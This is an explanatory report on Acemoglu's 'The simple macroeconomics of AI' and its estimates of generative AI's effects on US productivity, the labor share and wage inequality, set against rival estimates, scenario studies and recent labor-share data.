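# Acemoglu's estimate of generative AI's effects on inequality and welfare

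## The paper and the model behind the estimates

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Forecasts of its economic effects vary widely. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs predicted a 7% rise in global gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, and some economists have described scenarios in which output doubles within ten years. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a 2024 Nobel laureate, estimates a much smaller gain for the United States, around 1% of GDP over a decade.

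Acemoglu also argues that AI will widen the gap between the incomes of capital owners and workers. He finds no evidence that it will narrow pay gaps among workers, even though the weakest performers gained most from it in early experiments. He warns that some new activities AI makes possible, such as online manipulation and cyberattacks, could raise GDP while lowering welfare.

A draft circulated in April 2024. Acemoglu issued the paper in May as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organization. The final text was online by October, and the journal *Economic Policy* printed it in 2025. The numbers changed slightly between versions, so two sets are in use. *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh's summary for MIT's business school, gives the draft's figures, with GDP rising by about 1.1% and at most 1.8%. The maximum in the journal version is 1.56%,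 and this report uses the journal's figures from here on.

### An economy made of tasks

In the model, the economy makes a single final good by combining a large number of tasks. A task is a unit of work that production needs, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice. Total output Y depends on the output y(z) of every task z, from 0 up to N:

Y = B × [ ∫ y(z)^((σ−1)/σ) dz ]^(σ/(σ−1))

B stands for the general efficiency of the economy. The parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Acemoglu sets it at 0.5, following an estimate by Humlum (2021). At that value, when one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, firms use only about 5% more of it, so its share of spending falls.

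Either labor or capital can perform a task, and the two are perfect substitutes within it, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper. The paper ranks tasks by labor's advantage over capital, with capital performing those below a threshold, labeled I, and labor performing those above it. Markets are competitive and the supply of labor is fixed, so everyone finds work at some wage. In the model, workers who lose tasks to machines therefore earn less but don't become unemployed.

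AI can change this economy through four channels:

- **Automation:** capital, including software, takes over a task that labor did, and the threshold I moves up.
- **Task complementarity:** AI makes workers more productive in tasks they still do, for instance by giving them better information or by handling part of the job.
- **Deepening of automation:** AI improves machines in tasks that machines already do, such as automated IT security.
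- **New tasks:** AI gives rise to activities that did not exist before, and N grows.

Acemoglu's productivity estimate includes only automation and task complementarity. He leaves out the deepening of automation because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software took over. He leaves out new tasks partly because nobody has good measurements of them, and partly because he thinks the industry is focused on automation and on making money from personal data instead. He also excludes faster scientific progress because large advances in science seem unlikely to matter within ten years.

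That last exclusion has drawn the sharpest criticism. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects in general but omits the most important ones. It also argues that productivity growth could double if more fields of research came to rely on heavy computing. The objection is fair as a point about scope, because the estimate measures savings on work that the economy already does and does not quantify discoveries.

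### From tasks to the whole economy

Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem (1978) to calculate how cost savings on single tasks affect national total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, a small percentage fall in the cost of one task raises TFP by that percentage times the task's share of GDP. If a task makes up 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1%. The calculation can ignore the workers and machines that move between tasks in response. A competitive economy has already placed them efficiently, so small moves add almost nothing.

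The whole estimate then comes down to one line:

TFP gain = GDP share of the tasks AI affects × average cost saving in those tasks

This formula gives the same result whether the saving comes from replacing workers or from helping them, but the two have very different effects on wages.

Acemoglu based the GDP share on work by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had the language model GPT-4 rate some 19,000 tasks in a US government database of occupations by how much of each task AI could perform. He set to zero every task in which AI could affect half the activities or fewer, added up the rest by occupation, and weighted each occupation by its wage bill. Exposed tasks (those AI could affect) came to 20% of all US wages, which he took as their share of GDP.

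Firms will not use AI everywhere they could, because in many places it costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, software that interprets images, and found it worth its cost in 23% of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied that figure to every kind of AI because he had no other source, though he says this is "not an innocuous" step. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of GDP.

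The cost saving comes from two experiments with office writing and customer service, which together suggest that AI cuts labor costs by 27%. Labor is only part of what production costs. In the industries where the exposed tasks lie, its share is 53.5%, so the saving on total costs is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. The result is:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

TFP is thus 0.66% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI.

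Acemoglu thinks even this figure is too high, because the experiments covered work that suits AI unusually well. He separates easy-to-learn tasks from hard-to-learn ones. An easy task, such as his example of boiling an egg, has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because many conditions could explain it, much depends on the patient's history, and no large body of data records which diagnoses were right. An AI model can only imitate doctors in such a case, and without a measure of success it cannot distinguish the best doctors from the average ones.

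Acemoglu's research assistant labeled a sample of 500 of the 4,089 exposed tasks as easy or hard by hand, and a machine-learning program extended the labels to the rest. Easy tasks made up 72.6% of exposed work, weighted by wages. Acemoglu assumed a labor saving of 7% for hard tasks, half of what the customer service experiment had found. No data on hard tasks existed, and he presents the number as a judgment. This assumption lowers the TFP gain to 0.53%.

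GDP rises by more than TFP because cheaper production leads firms to invest. If capital grows in step with output, GDP rises by 0.93% with the hard-task adjustment and 1.16% without it. In a fuller version of Acemoglu's model, newly automated tasks require additional equipment, and the figures are 1.40% and 1.56%. This version assumes that all the investment takes place within the ten years and that investors do not demand a higher return. Its extra GDP does not benefit consumers, because households fund the added investment by consuming less.

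### How far the inputs are disputed

The formula itself is common ground. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own readings of the literature into it and got a TFP gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison last revised in November 2026, sets the two side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
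|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The center also lists scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which range from 0.7% to 13.4% over only six years.

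No single input explains the tenfold gap, and some of the four differences are better founded than others. The labor share is hardly a disagreement, because Aghion and Bunel, writing in June 2024, used the 57% that Acemoglu was using at the time. For cost savings, they include a third experiment, with programmers, which Acemoglu excluded as too narrow. They also use the customer service gain after several months, about 25%, while he uses the average of 14%.

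Aghion and Bunel's case is strongest on profitability. The 23% is the share that was profitable to automate at the costs of the time, and they point out that using it for a ten-year forecast assumes AI gets no cheaper in those ten years. Computing costs had been falling by 22% a year. At that pace, Svanberg and colleagues project that the profitable share would reach about 50% within a decade. Acemoglu replies that computing is only one of the costs of using AI, along with data and programming. He considers even a 10% yearly decline in total cost aggressive, and that would raise the share to only 30% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%. Putting 50% into his calculation and changing nothing else gives a TFP gain of 1.4%.

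The 60% figure for exposure is less well supported. It comes from a study that rated occupations by the abilities they require, whereas two studies that rated individual tasks found 18.5% and 19.9%. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their source does not measure shares of GDP, and they assume that its figure is similar to the GDP share. They took care over the other inputs, but exposure is the largest of the four differences, so their 6.8% looks less secure. Their range is wide, from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of growth a year. They also made a separate check against past technologies, which assumes that AI is comparable to them. A boost like that from electricity in 1920s Europe would add 1.3 points a year, and one like that from computers in the United States around 2000 would add 0.8.

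### What has changed since the inputs were measured

Most of the data behind the estimate date from 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 supplied the exposure ratings, and the writing experiment behind the 27% used ChatGPT-3.5 on assignments of 20 to 30 minutes. Newer models can do much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which rate a task by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months. After adding far longer tasks in its update, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to the same article.

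Progress has been slower on tasks whose answers nobody can check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said the shortfall on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

These findings suggest that a measurable outcome matters as much as Acemoglu supposed in his distinction between easy and hard tasks. A simple link between action and outcome seems to matter much less, since a long software project involves many interacting choices. Acemoglu had noticed this possibility himself with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The problem is enormously complex, but the right answer is observable, and with enough computing power the system could outdo people.

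But the distinction between easy and hard tasks has little effect on the productivity estimate. If every hard task turned out to be easy, the TFP gain would go from 0.53% back to 0.66%. The size of the cost saving matters more, since the same formula would give a gain of about 2% if AI cut labor costs in the affected tasks by 80% instead of 27%. A much larger gain would require AI to spread to more of the economy, and the evidence on that is mixed. Acemoglu cited a survey in which fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly, though most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on national productivity to be small so far. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026)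 expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit AI's effects more than any lack of capability does.

The claims about distribution depend on these inputs to different degrees. Acemoglu's wage calculations start from the same 4.6% of affected work, so if that share is too low, they understate both the displacement of workers and the gain in output. They also depend on σ, which the productivity formula does not use. His figure for harmful activities draws on separate data about social media and spending on IT security, so even a tenfold error in the productivity estimate would not affect it.

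## Why the model predicts a wider gap between capital and labor income

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. When total wages grow more slowly than output, the labor share falls and capital income grows faster than labor income. Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap in this way, for reasons that follow from his wage equation.

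### The labor share in the model

In a competitive market, workers earn the value of what one more unit of their work adds to output. From that condition Acemoglu derives the wage w:

w = (Y/L)^(1/σ) × (B × A)^((σ−1)/σ) × G^(1/σ)

Output Y, efficiency B and σ come from the production formula. L is the supply of labor, and A is labor's productivity across all its tasks. G stands for an integral that measures how much work remains with labor:

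G = ∫ γ(z)^(σ−1) dz, from I to N

Here γ(z) is labor's productivity in task z. The integral covers only the tasks people do, from the automation threshold I up to the last task N.

The labor share is total wages divided by output, or wL/Y. Putting the wage equation into that ratio gives:

labor share = [Y / (B × A × L)]^((1−σ)/σ) × G^(1/σ)

At Acemoglu's value of σ = 0.5, the exponents become 1 and 2:

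labor share = Y / (B × A × L) × G²

The fraction compares output with the amount of work that labor can supply, so it rises when labor is scarce relative to everything else in production. G² falls as labor loses tasks.

Automation raises the threshold I, which shrinks G and lowers the labor share. It also raises output, which pushes the labor share back up, but by less. When a machine takes over a task, the machine's owner receives the money that used to pay workers for it, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. If machines take over 1% of labor's work at a saving of 27%, and the return on capital stays constant, a labor share of 60% falls to about 59.5%.

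AI can also lower the labor share in a less obvious way, by making workers more productive. With σ below 1, firms need labor's tasks and machines' tasks in fairly fixed proportions. Extra output from workers is of limited use without extra output from machines, so the price of workers' output falls. At σ = 0.5, a 1% increase in what workers produce lowers the price of their tasks by 2% relative to the price of machines' tasks.

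As an example, take a capital share of 0.4, hold the amount of capital fixed, and let labor productivity rise by 1%:

- Output rises by 0.6%, which is labor's 60% share times 1%.
- Wages rise by 0.2%. In the wage equation, output enters with an exponent of 2 and labor productivity with an exponent of −1, so the change is 2 × 0.6% − 1%.
- Capital income rises by 1.2%, although the owners of capital have done nothing new.
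- The labor share falls from 60% to about 59.8%.

The wage gain in this example equals (σ − capital share) / σ, so it is zero when the capital share equals σ and negative when the share is higher. Acemoglu concludes that task complementarity will not raise wages much, because the US capital share is already near 0.4.

One of the two conditions for this result is that σ is below 1. If it were exactly 1, wages would keep pace with output, and if it were higher, the labor share would rise. Korinek and colleagues also use 0.5, which they trace to Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations, but they note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

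The other condition is that capital adjusts slowly. If investors add machines until the return on capital returns to its original level, machines' output grows by 1% too. Total output and wages then both rise by 1%, and the labor share does not change. Korinek and colleagues' equations have the same property. Making workers more productive therefore lowers the labor share only until investment catches up, while automation lowers it even after that.

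### The estimate of 0.31 percentage points

Acemoglu predicts in his abstract that the gap between capital and labor income will widen, but neither the abstract nor Economic Policy's summary of the draft, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gives a size. Near the end of the paper, he estimates that GDP will rise by 1.40% over ten years, average wages by 0.77%, and the capital share by about 0.31 percentage points.

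These three numbers do not quite fit together. Acemoglu does not show the last step, but it is easy to reconstruct. With a fixed supply of labor, the fall in the labor share is roughly the labor share times the difference between GDP growth and wage growth. His labor share for the private sector is 0.57, which gives:

0.57 × (1.40 − 0.77) = 0.36

The published 0.31 matches his other set of results, which ignores the difference between easy and hard tasks. There GDP rises by 1.56% and wages by 1.01%:

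0.57 × (1.56 − 1.01) = 0.31

The slip is small, but the comparison shows that less capable AI widens the gap more, which the paper does not discuss. If AI saves less money on hard tasks, workers lose the same tasks while the economy gains less. By the same arithmetic, workers receive about 37% of the added GDP in the more optimistic case and 31% in the less optimistic one.

Two assumptions bias the estimate in opposite directions. Acemoglu treats all exposure to AI as automation because his data cannot separate tasks that AI takes over from tasks in which it helps people. This probably overstates the shift to capital, since helping workers does not change the labor share once investment has adjusted. He also assumes that investors require the same return on capital as before, but acknowledges that a large wave of investment might raise it, which would lower the labor share further.

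The constant return on capital also means that average wages must rise. All output goes either to workers or to owners of capital. If the economy produces more with the same machines and workers, and each machine still earns its owner the same amount, the extra income has to go to workers. Acemoglu notes that average wages could fall if the return on capital rose.

### Channels the estimate leaves out

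Acemoglu excludes the deepening of automation, in which AI improves machines at work they already do. In his equations, this raises the labor share when σ is below 1, because better machines increase output Y without changing labor's productivity or its set of tasks. In the earlier example, if capital rather than labor becomes 1% more productive, output rises by 0.4%, wages rise by 0.8%, and the labor share rises from 60% to about 60.2%. The labor share rises by a similar amount if investment adjusts fully.

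Acemoglu states that new tasks for people also raise the labor share, but he leaves them out too. The predicted widening of the gap therefore depends on which channels he chose to count. His estimate includes only automation, which lowers the labor share, and excludes two channels that would raise it.

A small improvement in existing machines and software could reverse the result. Under the paper's equations, with a capital share of 0.43, their productivity would need to rise by an average of about 1.5% over ten years, across all the work capital does, to cancel the 0.31 points. A 15% improvement in a tenth of that work would have the same effect.

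Acemoglu excludes deepening because, he argues, generative AI affects different tasks from older automation. He draws on a finding by Eloundou and colleagues that jobs highly exposed to AI tend to have little exposure to robots. The LessWrong post that criticized him for leaving out scientific progress also objects to this exclusion. It says that transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, already improve work that machines do, by helping to train robots, drive cars and detect credit card fraud. It also argues that the second industrial revolution consisted mostly of deepening, since electricity, machine tools and cheap steel improved processes that were already mechanized, and that US growth in that period was the fastest on record.

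The critic has the stronger argument. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks from a database of human occupations, so their data can show which jobs AI might affect but not whether it improves an existing machine. Acemoglu also applies his estimates to all AI, including computer vision, and his own examples of deepening are IT security, inventory control and quality control. The paper lacks the direct evidence needed to rule out an average improvement of 1.5%, though chatbots may do little for a welding robot within ten years.

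### Forecasts of a much larger shift

Korinek and colleagues expect the labor share to fall in every scenario they consider. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published their work in September 2026. Their model resembles Acemoglu's, with the same σ, but it adds unemployment, new tasks for workers and a return on capital that rises when capital is scarce. The scenarios run to the start of 2030, and percentage changes are relative to an economy without AI:

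| Scenario | Labor's tasks done with AI | GDP | Average wage | Capital income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | – | – | – | 60.0% |
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | +0.7% | +3.1% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | +2.1% | +18.9% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | 30% | +32.4% | +9.7% | +81.4% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario also assumes that AI automates half the tasks it performs and helps workers with the rest, and that one new task for people appears for every two that AI automates. The extreme scenario assumes that AI automates 90% of the tasks it performs and that no new tasks appear.

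An approximate formula for the labor share shows where the fall comes from. In the substantial scenario, the loss of tasks, net of new ones, reduces the labor share by about 6.8% of its starting value. Spending then shifts back toward labor's tasks because the automated work has become cheaper, which restores about 2%. The higher return on capital lowers the share by another 1.5%. Together these effects reduce it by about 3.7 percentage points, close to the 3.9 points in the full solution.

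The modest scenario also raises a question about Acemoglu's estimate, because labor's share of income falls by 0.6 points in the scenario, about twice as much as in his estimate, despite far less displacement. The two have almost the same gain in GDP and affect nearly the same amount of work, 4% in the scenario and 4.6% in his estimate. But Korinek and colleagues assume that AI automates only half of that work and that new tasks replace half of what it automates.

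Acemoglu's simple model implies a larger shift of income from labor to capital than the 0.31 percentage points he published. If machines take over 4.6% of labor's work and wages are 57% of income, about 2.6% of income moves from workers to capital. Lower prices for the automated work reduce that to roughly 2.2 points, seven times the published figure. Acemoglu obtained his number from a fuller version of the model with many industries and groups of workers, and the paper does not explain why the two results differ so much. The published figure therefore looks too low for the amount of automation he assumes. Existing machines would have to become about 10% more productive to cancel a 2.2-point shift, so deepening would be less likely to reverse it than a 0.31-point shift.

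The largest shifts depend on assumptions that nobody can yet verify. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and Peter McCrory, a co-author and an economist at Anthropic, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). The researchers surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran their answers through the model, which gave a median labor share of 57.2% in 2030. About 10% of respondents held views consistent with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic's companion page, *What will our economic future look like?*

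The return on capital changes the size of the shift but not its direction. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the labor share in the extreme scenario still falls to 49.1%. If capital is much scarcer than Korinek and colleagues assume, it falls to 41.2%, and average wages are 9.2% lower than without AI. They acknowledge that they also leave out improvements to machines in tasks that capital already did before 2024, and that these improvements could help sustain the labor share. Their scenarios therefore probably overstate the fall.

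Other economists are planning for a possible shift of income from labor to capital. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, include a higher capital share in some of their long-term scenarios for federal debt.

### The US labor share so far

The labor share was falling long before generative AI existed. It stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). It reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

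That is a fall of at least seven points in 25 years, or around 0.3 points a year. Acemoglu's effect for a whole decade is about as large as one average year of the existing decline, so it would be hard to detect. The figure for that quarter was first 52.9%, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, and later 52.8%, a difference one third the size of the effect. A shift like the one in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, nearly four points by 2030, would be easy to detect.

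Workers' share of income depends on how it is defined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides pay and benefits by the value added by nonfarm businesses, in a series that begins in 1947. The Commerce Department divides them by gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy. On that measure, workers received 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That year was on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income.

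None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Economists have attributed the long decline to earlier automation, foreign trade, the growth of dominant firms, weaker unions and an aging population. The headline of Roytburg (2026), *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, places the record low "before the AI boom even begins". Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as "relatively muted", which they say fits both a modest future and the early stage of a more extreme one.

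Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, thinks AI is already making the decline steeper, through a mechanism missing from Acemoglu's model. He argues that spending on data centers is crowding out investment in housing, factories and other sectors. Data centers employ very few people for the capital they use, so the economy's demand for labor falls. He expects slower wage growth and perhaps falling real wages, but not mass unemployment.

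Krugman's argument is about building AI systems, while Acemoglu's is about using them, so both could be right. Krugman's depends on investment funds being limited. Acemoglu assumes an unlimited supply of capital at a constant return, in which case data centers would not displace factories. Crowding out should ease if the building boom slows, whereas a task that machines have taken over usually stays automated.

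### Income shares and inequality between people

A larger capital share does not by itself increase inequality between households. If every household owned the same amount of capital, moving income from wages to profits would not change the gaps between them. Acemoglu's simple model has one representative household that does all the consuming, so it cannot show who gains from a higher capital share.

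When income shifts from labor to capital, the effect on a group's share of total income depends on the difference between its share of capital and its share of wages. Suppose, for illustration, that the richest tenth of households owned 70% of capital and earned 30% of wages. Each percentage point of national income that moved from labor to capital would raise their share of total income by 0.4 points. Acemoglu's estimated shift of 0.31 points would raise it by about 0.12 points, and the extreme scenario's shift of 15 points would raise it by 6.

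Krugman calls a model with only two classes "much too simplistic", because neither workers nor capitalists are a uniform group. He argues that in recent years a growing share of the economy's rewards has gone to a small group that lives mainly off its assets. If he is right, a further shift toward capital would mostly benefit people who are already rich.

Workers' total income can rise even as labor's share of income falls. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, because workers receive a smaller fraction of a much larger economy. Nearly all of the added income goes to owners of capital. Total pay in the office and professional occupations that AI affects falls by 31%, and pay in other occupations rises by almost the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security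 and Medicare, would restore the losers' income.

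## Whether AI narrows pay gaps between workers

Even if a larger share of income goes to capital, pay among workers could become more equal. Some economists expected this after three early experiments found that AI helped the weakest performers most.

### The early experiments

Acemoglu discusses three studies from 2023, including the two behind his estimate of cost savings:

- Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to build a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 55.8% less time.
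- Noy and Zhang gave office professionals short writing assignments, such as press releases. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and their quality scores were 18% higher.
- Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed a company as it introduced an AI assistant for customer service staff. Staff with the assistant resolved problems about 14% faster on average, but the top fifth did not improve at all.

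David Autor, another MIT economist, was cautiously optimistic in 2024 that AI could help rebuild middle-class jobs. The Economist forecast a "blue-collar bonanza".

The experiments compared people doing the same work. A slow programmer may still earn far more than an excellent cleaner, so smaller gaps among programmers might not reduce inequality across the economy. The experiments also could not detect job losses, because every participant received a task.

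Later studies support the finding for simple work only. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that novices tend to gain most in simple tasks, while results for complex tasks are mixed. Over 70% of the experiments in the review used simple tasks. Some of the novices' gains may also come from pasting in AI output unchanged, which is closer to automation than to learning.

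AI may instead widen gaps in performance when people choose for themselves what to use it for. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) describes a study of entrepreneurs in which low performers did 0.11 standard deviations worse with AI and high performers did 0.20 better. This may be because high performers have the practical knowledge to use AI well.

### How helping low-skill workers can widen the gap

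In Acemoglu's simplest model, high-skill and low-skill workers differ only in how much they produce, so AI that narrows the output gap also narrows the pay gap. He then constructs a case in which such AI widens the pay gap because workers can move between tasks.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from his paper. An economy has 100 low-skill and 100 high-skill workers. Each unit of its product requires one unit of a simple task and one unit of a complex task. AI raises output in the simple task only, and it helps low-skill workers more:

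| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task, output per low-skill worker | 1 | 3 |
| Simple task, output per high-skill worker | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Complex task, output per low-skill worker | 1 | 1 |
| Complex task, output per high-skill worker | 2 | 2 |
| High-skill workers doing the simple task | about 29 | 0 |
| Low-skill workers doing the complex task | 0 | 25 |
| Pay of a low-skill worker, in units of product | 0.57 | 0.75 |
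| Pay of a high-skill worker, in units of product | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| Ratio of high-skill to low-skill pay | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Before AI, the low-skill workers cannot do enough of the simple task by themselves, so some high-skill workers do it too. In that task, a high-skill worker produces 1.5 times as much as a low-skill worker and so earns 1.5 times as much. High-skill workers must earn the same in the complex task as in the simple one, because otherwise they would switch to the task that paid more.

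With AI, the 100 low-skill workers could produce 300 units of the simple task, but the 100 high-skill workers could produce only 200 units of the complex one. The price of simple work falls until all the high-skill workers have left it and 25 low-skill workers have moved to complex work. The complex task is now the only one both groups do, and a high-skill worker produces twice as much of it, so the pay ratio rises to 2. Low-skill workers still earn about 31% more than before, but high-skill workers earn 75% more.

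The example shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely. If AI had raised output in the simple task to only 1.2 and 1.6, some high-skill workers would still be doing it, and the pay gap would have narrowed to a ratio of 1.33. The gap widens only if AI more than doubles low-skill workers' output in the simple task, though this threshold would be lower if fewer high-skill workers did simple work to begin with. Among the three early experiments, only the one with programmers found that AI more than doubled output on average, and it tested a single well-defined assignment.

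The result also requires tasks to be hard to substitute for one another (σ below 1). If σ were above 1, demand for simple work would rise so much as it became cheaper that workers would move into it instead of being pushed out.

### The estimate for 500 groups of workers

Since either outcome is possible in theory, Acemoglu uses data. He divides American workers into 500 groups by education, age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. A group's exposure depends on which occupations its wages come from. If 5% of a group's wages came from fully exposed occupations, he would count 5% of its work as displaced.

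The effect on each group's pay then has four parts:

- The **productivity effect** raises demand for every group by the same percentage as output grows.
- **Industry shifts** change demand as AI alters prices and consumers spend their money differently.
- The **displacement effect** lowers demand for a group that loses tasks.
- **Ripple effects** spread the losses, as displaced workers compete for tasks that other groups do.

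Before industry shifts and ripple effects, the change in pay is (output growth − displacement) / σ. For the average worker, with σ at 0.5, that is (1.4% − 4.6%) / 0.5, or a loss of 6.4%. Acemoglu then adds industry shifts and ripple effects to get the full effect over ten years:

| Education | Work displaced by AI | Direct pay effect | Full pay effect | Work displaced by automation, 1980–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
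| Less than high school | 3.2% | −3.6% | +1.3% | 26.9% |
| High school | 4.6% | −6.5% | +0.8% | 27.1% |
| Some college | 4.9% | −7.1% | +1.1% | 18.9% |
| Bachelor's degree | 5.2% | −7.7% | +0.4% | 6.8% |
| Postgraduate degree | 4.1% | −5.3% | +0.8% | 3.4% |
| Average worker | 4.6% | −6.4% | +0.8% | 21.1% |

The share of work displaced by earlier automation was about eight times as large for high school graduates as for people with postgraduate degrees. For AI, the share is only 1.6 times as large for the most exposed education group as for the least exposed. The pace of displacement is similar, at about 0.5% of work a year for AI and 0.6% for the earlier period. Acemoglu expects AI to increase inequality less than robots and older software did, mainly because its effects reach all education levels.

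Acemoglu also finds no reduction in inequality. The spread of pay between the 500 groups, measured as the standard deviation of log wages, rises from 0.35 to 0.36. Both figures are rounded, so the true increase could be much smaller than 0.01. Pay rises most for people who did not finish high school, but results vary widely among groups with little education. He attributes the increase in the spread to that variation.

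Women with little education are likely to lose from AI, especially white women born in the United States, whose real wages fall in Acemoglu's estimate. A review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also reports that women are more exposed to AI, with 8.5% of their jobs in high-income countries highly exposed, compared with 3.9% of men's.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

The ripple effects are the least reliable part of the calculation. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated them from US data for 1980–2016, when robots and software mostly displaced workers without college degrees. Acemoglu acknowledges that AI's ripple effects could be quite different, but no data on them existed. For example, an office worker with a degree who loses tasks to AI may compete for different jobs than a displaced factory worker did.

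Adjusting for ripple effects and industry shifts turns an average loss of 6.4% into a gain of 0.8% and shrinks the range between education groups from 4.1 percentage points to 0.9. Acemoglu does not explain the change of sign. His assumption of a constant return on capital means that the average must rise, but how the gains are divided between groups depends heavily on estimates from an earlier period.

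A more basic problem is that Acemoglu counts all exposure to AI as automation. This excludes task complementarity, which is how AI would help weaker workers catch up. He acknowledges that the results could differ if AI helps some groups more than others. His finding of "no evidence that AI will reduce inequality" is weaker than it sounds, because he left out the mechanism most likely to reduce it.

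Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, include a mechanism they call simplification, in which AI lowers the skill a task requires. They estimated their model from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey. In their data, a worker who falls one point short of a task's skill requirement, on a seven-point scale, is 4.3% less productive at it. They then used language models to estimate how far AI would lower each task's skill requirements.

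Their results are much more favorable to low-paid workers. They measure inequality with the 90–10 ratio, which divides the pay of a worker near the top of the wage distribution by that of a worker near the bottom. This ratio falls by 13% if AI progresses slowly, 24% if moderately and 33% if rapidly. Without simplification, inequality rises slightly, much as in Acemoglu's estimate. They therefore disagree with Acemoglu mostly about whether AI lets less skilled people do skilled work.

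Althoff and Reichardt also assume that occupations are easier to substitute for one another than Acemoglu's tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 1.57, which weakens the mechanism behind his counterexample. But their result does not seem to depend on this assumption, because they found similar effects on inequality in a version with an elasticity of 0.9 between occupations in the same industry.

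Althoff and Reichardt's finding that AI narrows pay gaps is plausible, but the size of the effect is less certain. Their ratings agree with expert assessments and early experiments, but most of the experiments tested simple tasks. Low-skill workers have also been slower to adopt AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adoption, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15% instead of 24% in the moderate case, and the average wage gain drops from 28% to 0.3%. These are long-run effects, so they could be smaller within Acemoglu's ten-year period.

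Averages for demographic groups can also hide large differences within each group. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model jobs as bundles of tasks and find that automation has large and uneven effects on earnings by changing which tasks matter in a job. If AI took over bookkeeping, for example, an accountant who was best at advising clients could earn more while a colleague in the same demographic group who was best at bookkeeping earned less.

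A worker's role may be a more useful dividing line than education. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model pay as growing faster than GDP for workers needed to build AI, falling for workers AI can replace, and growing in line with GDP for everyone else. A machine learning engineer's pay could therefore rise while a routine programmer's falls, even if they have the same degree.

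### Pay and jobs since 2022

The US college wage premium, the percentage by which graduates earn more than other workers, has fallen since 2022. Slower wage growth in AI-exposed occupations, which employ many graduates, accounts for about 28% of the fall, according to Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). By 2026, wages in a fully exposed occupation, relative to wages in one with no exposure, were 8% to 9% lower than they would otherwise have been.

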